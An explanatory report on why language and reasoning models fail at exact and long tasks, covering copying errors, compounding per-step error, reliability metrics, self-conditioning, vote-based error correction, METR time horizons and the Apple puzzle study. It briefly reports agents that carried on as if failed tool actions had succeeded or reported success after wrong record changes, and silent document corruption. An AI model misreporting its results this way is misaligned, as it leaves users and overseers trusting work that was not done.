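# Why language and reasoning models fail at exact and complex tasks

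## What do strict correctness and complexity demand of a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one token after another. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all built on language models. They answer questions, write software and handle office work, and in 2026 they began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. These abilities are hard to reconcile with the mistakes they make in clerical work that takes no ingenuity.

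*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog.

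Five months earlier, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, had tested five leading models on a much simpler task. Each model received a list of 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements and had to write the same numbers as a Python list. An answer counted as correct only if every number matched. The five models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed a substantial share of the copying tests, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs.

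The test was designed to be hard. The measurements came from simulated oscillations that repeat every two to ten values, so the same stretch of numbers recurs dozens of times and it is easy to lose one's place. The team also switched off the models' preliminary reasoning in two cases and set it low in a third. Frontier models copy less repetitive material, such as random strings, almost flawlessly, according to an experiment summarized in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026). But given 300 copies of a single character, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another. Real documents fall in between. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced passages exactly 97% of the time for code, 77% for literature and 56% for contracts. Repetition alone can hardly explain that order, since code is repetitive too.

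Failures from 2024 or even 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do now. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that critics had diagnosed a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models shortly before such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a reasoning model solved a well-known open research problem in a single attempt. Models have also improved quickly at office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated support tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. OpenAI's o3-pro, a 2025 model, completed 19% of its attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5%. Newer models do not always do better, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 58% on the same tasks, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65%.

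### How a model writes

At each step the network reads everything so far, meaning the user's request and whatever the model has already written, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get 0.97, with many thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Ordinary software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

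$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Sampling means picking each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If the network gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$. A low temperature therefore favors the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software takes the top one. Because of sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

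Turning off sampling does not eliminate copying errors. Wen and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the copies still contained mistakes. If the network ranks the wrong digit first, a temperature of zero makes the error more consistent instead of correcting it.

A more basic difficulty is keeping track of position. A conventional program that copies a list keeps a counter for the next item. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that a language model has no such counter and must reconstruct its position from the text so far at every step, so it may skip an item or write one twice when many stretches of that text look alike. The model also does not go back and erase mistakes. Each token, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for the next, so one error can lead to others in the rest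 of the output.

### How training produces a reasoning model

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to lower the average loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the network gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The word "average" matters here. A network that stumbles over one digit in a thousand-token table has nearly the same loss as one that gets the whole table right, yet only the second table is usable. Haque and colleagues make this point about exact copying: the objective rewards good prediction on the whole and guarantees nothing about a long output being perfect.

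Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training is everything done to the model afterwards. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Using a program is much cheaper than collecting human preferences.

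Reinforcement learning on checkable answers turned language models into reasoning models, which write out their working at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. In outline, the model samples a group of solutions to one problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the update makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a base model with no worked examples. Later editions of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) list its rewards as one for a correct answer or working code and one for keeping to the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement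 learning. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, made up of the best of the model's own solutions and material on other tasks. A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The accuracy reward in this recipe depends on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step receives the same accuracy reward as a sound one.

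### What makes a task exact or complex, and how answers go wrong

In an exact-answer task, one wrong step or symbol makes the whole result wrong, whereas an essay with one clumsy sentence is still an essay. For example, an allowlist is the list of users or machines that a security system lets in. If a model copies only 499 of 500 entries, the result is a different security policy, and the software that uses it will run without reporting an error.

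Compositional complexity, a separate matter, is the number of dependent steps that must be combined to reach the answer. For example, starting with 7, doubling it, subtracting 3 and squaring the result gives 14, then 11, then 121. Anyone who writes 15 at the first step will get 144 at the end, even if they do every later step correctly. Copying an allowlist takes far more writing, but misspelling the fifth entry does not change what the sixth should be. A long task therefore need not be deep in this sense, and the arithmetic puzzle is slightly deep despite being short.

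A model is brittle when its answer changes because of a change in the question that should not matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a customer-service agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They measure brittleness by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The measure is lenient because an agent that fails ten more tasks after rewording, but completes ten others it had previously failed, still gets a perfect score.

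A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. If a company's report gives no profit figure and a model's summary lists a profit of $14 million, that figure is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents something, such as a journal article, a quotation, or a test run that never took place.

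These terms describe the output, but the remedy depends on where the process went wrong. Suppose a customer wants a refund for one of two items in an order, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. If the model uses a 60-day limit, it has made an error of knowledge, which the correct policy text would fix. If it has the right limit but refunds the wrong item, it has made an error of execution, and more facts will not help. If the refund fails and the model reports to the customer that the money is on its way, it has made an error of reporting. This error can do the most damage because it removes the customer's reason to check.

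Copying errors are almost purely errors of execution, since the correct answer is in the prompt. Failures on the office tasks of Li and colleagues also seem to be largely errors of execution, because the models could consult the company's policies and records throughout. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failed runs involved a problem with tools, such as a lookup that found nothing, from which the model did not recover. Sometimes the model carried on as if the action had succeeded. Another 10% ended with a wrong change to the records, and in some of these the model reported success. Li and colleagues sorted the runs by their most visible symptom and do not claim to have found the causes. Still, few of these failures seem to come from missing knowledge of the world.

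### Three ways to score repeated tries

Since a model's answers vary from one try to the next, a single success or failure says little. Evaluators run each task several times and can then report the average success rate, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* tries succeeds (written pass@k), or the share on which all *k* succeed (written pass^k). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the last of these in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, on the ground that a business needs the same request to work every time. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates for that task are

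$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the evaluator averages each over all tasks.

The scores can differ greatly. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each try, independent of the others, at least one of five tries will succeed 99.999% of the time (1 − 0.1⁵), but all five will succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The model is almost perfect for someone who can recognize a correct answer and discard the rest, but someone who must rely on every answer will get at least one error in about two in five batches.

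This partly explains the puzzle of the theorem and the table. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard any number of the model's failed attempts and keep the one that passes, while a clerk who asks for a copied table usually accepts the first attempt.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which complicates the arithmetic. Two models could both average 60% if model A always solves the same six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each one.

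| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five tries | 60% | 99% |
| All five tries | 60% | 8% |

Although the average does not show a difference between the two models, they suit different users. Model A is safer for routine work because its users can learn which tasks not to give it, while Model B is better for users who can check its answers.

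Current models lie between these extremes. Li and colleagues gave models 20 tries at each task. Claude Opus 5 averaged a 66.5% success rate and succeeded in all 20 tries on 47.5% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 tries on only about 0.03% of them, so it must handle many tasks almost without fail. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, only nine points lower, but succeeded in all 20 tries on 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time. Coding agents show a similar spread over only three tries. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that the share of tasks they solve at least once is two to three times the share they solve every time.

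Published results often hide all this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only the average, too often from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. However, their index also measures how consistent a model's costs and steps are, so a flat score does not mean that wrong answers are as common as before.

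The choice of score also matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when each model had a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce answers they could already produce occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that this score, pass@k, gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, which is a real concern when a model has hundreds of chances to arrive at a short numerical answer. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better at every number of tries.

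*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that under the standard method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every sampled solution is wrong, because the checker has nothing to reward. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to bring such problems within the model's reach. Neither side disputes that reinforcement learning raises the success rate of a single try, which is all that most users make.

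## How do small errors add up over a long task?

The success rate of a single try depends heavily on how many steps the try contains. Let *p* be the model's per-step accuracy, the probability that it carries out one step correctly. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that an error at one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. The model then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and a whole task of *n* steps with probability

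$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

The chance of success, $p^n$, falls to a chosen level *s* after $n = \ln s / \ln p$ steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 (0.693/0.01005), and after about 693 when *p* = 0.999.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

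Removing nine errors in ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short benchmarks can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it extends the task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. If the whole task must succeed 99 times in 100, however, the 99% model can be given only one step (last column).

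Correcting errors matters as much as avoiding them. If the model notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, only a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of steps leaves a lasting error. At a per-step accuracy of *p* = 0.99, fixing nine errors in ten has the same effect as raising that accuracy to 0.999. The formula is best used as a baseline, since real models can do better or worse than it predicts.

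### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. In the first experiment, the models had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

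A steady per-step accuracy of about 95% would produce that result, but the accuracy was not steady. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore did not make later turns count as wrong, and the score should have stayed level, but it fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so the length of the text alone lowered their accuracy. When the history contained errors, accuracy dropped in the largest models too, and more errors led to a larger drop. Sinha and colleagues call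 this self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from pretraining, since a column of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models that the team tested. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 was the same after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than the likely continuation. Removing the working of earlier turns from the conversation may also help, because the model then works through each turn afresh. This second explanation fits the team's finding that models without reasoning stayed accurate for longer when they were given only the most recent turns. Dropping older turns works for a running total, because they hardly matter once the total is known, but it would fail on tasks whose later steps depend on details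 from the beginning.

Instructions to double-check helped less. When the prompt told models to recheck their total on every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first and then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one reply. The team looked for the longest single list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get beyond six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the $p^n$ formula, an 80% success rate over 120 steps corresponds to one error in about 540 steps, and the same rate over 2,176 steps corresponds to one in about 9,750. Gemini 2.5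 Pro and GPT-5 would therefore score 99.8% and 99.99% on a test of single additions, where the difference between them would be barely visible.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long but simple tasks, including the puzzles in a much-debated Apple study, are failures to carry out a plan and are weak evidence about the ability to reason. Their task involves no planning, so it supports the claim about execution better than the claim about reasoning. They also read published records of failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats or builds on its own earlier mistakes. Those percentages rest on the researchers' judgment, since nobody tested the effect by altering the agents' histories.

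### The same steps are harder in a longer task

The $p^n$ formula also implies that the first 24 steps of a 48-step task are exactly as hard as a 24-step task. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* with 100 arithmetic problems. Each prompt gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model must multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Every step has a known right answer. Zhao ran each problem eight times at each length on Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model.

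When the task had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right, but when it had 48 steps, only 573 of 800 got the same first 24 right. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap came almost entirely from the last few of these 24 steps. Between steps 19 and 24, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it had another 24 steps to go.

Runs were far less reliable in the second half of the long task than in the first. If the second half had been as reliable as the first, the share of runs that got through all 48 steps would have been about 50 percentage points higher. A constant per-step accuracy cannot produce a gap that large.

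In a further experiment, Zhao varied the length of the coefficient lists separately from the number of steps requested. The longer lists accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, and for about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. Longer lists also led to longer chains of thought, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had more trouble finding the right entry or keeping their reasoning in order. Both models are small, and a frontier model might show the same weakness only with far longer lists.

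Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long task into short ones may therefore reduce errors, if someone can supply the correct value at the start of each.

### Voting on every move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks has $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves.

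Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the new position. The prompt also gives the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. No prompt includes the history of the game, so it contains no earlier mistakes for the model to imitate.

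A wrong position would still spoil everything after it, so MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. The chance that the right answer wins is easy to work out in the worst case, where every wrong vote goes to the same wrong move. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong move *k* ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the right move *k* ahead. It has *k* more right votes and *k* fewer wrong ones than the original, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable. Those are the odds in favor of the right move, and as a probability they become

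$$P(\text{right move wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With *p* = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Without voting, the probability of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly has more than 4,500 zeros after the decimal point. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds of a correct move to 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. That gives an average of 1.08 wrong moves per game and about a 34% chance of none. A lead of four takes about one extra call per move and raises the odds to about 96 million to 1, which gives an average of 0.011 wrong moves and a 99% chance of a perfect game.

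For the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning that OpenAI released in 2025. It made about one error in 1,000 moves on this task, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one call doesn't make an error in the next more likely. This was nearly true, and in an early test that ran 10,000 positions twice, no position produced an error both times. In the full game, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Very long or badly formatted replies were more likely to be wrong, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. MAKER discards such replies and asks again, which removed some of the shared errors.

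One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model reads a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistakes disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Voting doesn't help when most replies share an error like that. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%.

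This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over many direct answers from Gemma 3 barely lengthened the running-total tasks it could finish. MAKER's calls, by contrast, wrote out a short working before each move and started with a fresh context.

The method also needs a task that someone already knows how to divide. Each piece must be small enough for the model to get it right more often than not, and the answers must be easy to compare. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and two replies would almost never agree. The Tower of Hanoi fits these requirements well because the next call needs only the positions of 20 numbered disks on three pegs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program would also solve it, but they wanted to test whether model calls could be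 chained reliably at this scale.

In a first small trial, the model also had to break multiplication problems into parts itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a single right answer at every stage, and the approach has not yet been shown to work on tasks that lack one.

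### Documents that decay with each edit

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on simulated long document-editing tasks in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 rounds of editing, the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models had corrupted more.

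A loss of 25% over 20 rounds averages about 1.4% per round, but the damage was uneven. Laban and colleagues describe errors that were rare, severe and silent. A user who checks one edit will therefore often find nothing wrong and may stop checking. When a bad edit does occur, the next round starts from the damaged file.

The assumption that nothing repairs an error fits the editing of long documents well. In the Tower of Hanoi, five votes for the same move are easy to count. But two edited versions of a long contract may differ in dozens of harmless ways, which makes a missing clause hard to notice. Users can keep the original and compare each new version with it, but they then do some of the work they hoped to save.

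### Time horizons

Most real tasks have no natural count of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by timing human experts on it. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a smooth curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the agent may need only ten minutes.

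METR's latest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The results were weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

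Horizons at this length are rough estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's previous set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in that set were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had to guess the human time for many of the long ones. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

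The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

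### Does an agent have a half-life?

The $p^n$ model has a direct counterpart for time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has come. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the agent then completes a task of length *t* with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and *h* is a half-life in the same sense as for a radioactive atom. Doubling the task squares the probability of success. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them is fatal, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

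If the model is right, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR had measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model when Ord wrote, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) thought it implausible, because a two-day task probably differs from a two-hour task in more than length. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution,

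$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}},$$

in which λ sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. With *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task gets longer. Every model came out below 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post of February 2026, accepted the result and put the typical value at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, the person will do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

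Both curves can be compared with measured horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, from August 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |

Assuming a constant rate overestimates the 80% horizon in both cases, and by a wide margin for GPT-5. For a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, the same arithmetic gives an 80% horizon of about 13 hours at a constant rate and 6 hours with *k* = 0.6.

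The curves differ much more at higher required success rates. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes with a constant failure rate and about seven seconds with *k* = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

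Zhao shows that a falling failure rate cannot establish that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose that an agent never makes a mistake in half of all tasks, and gets each step right 98% of the time in the other half. The average per-step accuracy is 99%, so the simple formula predicts 50% success at 69 steps and 0.1% at 693. The true figures are 62% and 50%. The failure rate seems to fall with length because the agent fails the hard tasks early and only the easy ones are left, even though no task gets easier along the way. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

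Repeated runs of the same task give some idea of how much tasks differ. Zhao cites other researchers' count from METR's data, in which an agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task, and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For several frontier models, it seemed to rise.

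That last result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the coefficient experiment shows that such an assumption can fail. If long tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they come with more material to read, success will drop steeply with length even when the agent's failure rate never rises during a task. Checking whether each run is still correct at fixed points, on tasks that share the same opening steps, would show whether long tasks are harder from the start or the failure rate rises along the way.

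## What happens when the same puzzle is made larger?

Puzzles make such checks possible because a short program can test every move, and a puzzle can grow while its rules stay the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave four puzzles to reasoning models of early 2025 and enlarged each puzzle until the models failed. They reported an accuracy collapse, a fall from high accuracy to nearly zero as a task of the same kind grows. Critics published objections the month the paper appeared, and the team later revised it to answer them.

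The team turned to puzzles because mathematics benchmarks had given ambiguous results. On MATH-500, an established set of problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did about as well without reasoning as with it when both versions could use the same number of tokens on repeated tries. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, the reasoning versions did better, and their lead was wider in 2025 than in 2024. Human contestants scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the contest was not harder that year. The lead may have widened because the older problems had leaked into the training data.

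### Four puzzles and how they grow

The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue ones face each other in a row, with one empty space between them. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty space or jump into it over one checker of the other color. The two groups must change places, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

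In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. In Blocks World, the player takes two stacks of blocks apart and interleaves them into a single stack, moving one top block at a time. In both puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to *n*, the number of pairs or blocks.

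Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times without tools such as a program interpreter. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per try. A solution counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before it answers. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort and a smaller model derived from R1. They added a similar comparison of QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B for the NeurIPS conference.

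On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored almost zero, even with as many tries as fit within the same total token limit. The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi (255 or 511 moves), at about four checkers of each color in the checkers puzzle (24 moves), and at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing was so much harder because the web contains few worked examples beyond the smallest sizes.

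Claude's chains of thought also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then examined wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it found the right solution late, after several wrong ones, and on the largest it never found it. In one printed example, Claude solved a two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then repeated the solution six times. In another, it worked on a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs and rejected three legal sequences of moves as violations, then accepted a solution that broke the rule on the third trip.

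Reasoning length rose with puzzle size until close to the point of collapse, then fell. The fall was steepest in o3-mini and mild in Claude, and most replies were far below the token limit.

The team also put a solution procedure into the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still collapsed at about the same size. This surprised the researchers, because following a procedure should take less work than inventing one. But the Tower of Hanoi procedure is recursive. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the *n* − 1 back on top, so anyone following it by hand must remember every half-finished level. The million-move run described earlier used a simpler rule, which needs only the previous move and the current position. The Checker Jumping procedure is a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. It explains how to look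 for a solution without giving the next move, so the models' failure to benefit from it is weak evidence that they cannot carry out prescribed steps.

### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. One objection is that solutions to the larger puzzles don't fit within the token limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token reply has room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The revised Apple paper therefore leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

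But the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen first calculated that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move comes early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

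Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple team had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. The revised paper stops at five pairs. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues call the change a refinement, saying that six or more pairs need a four-seat boat, and point out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

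Another objection is that the models could have continued but stopped to keep their answers short. Lawsen cites a reply that breaks off a list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Together, the program and the unfinished list are good evidence that a model had the method but did not carry it out. Asking for the program is the better choice for someone who only needs the 32,767 moves.

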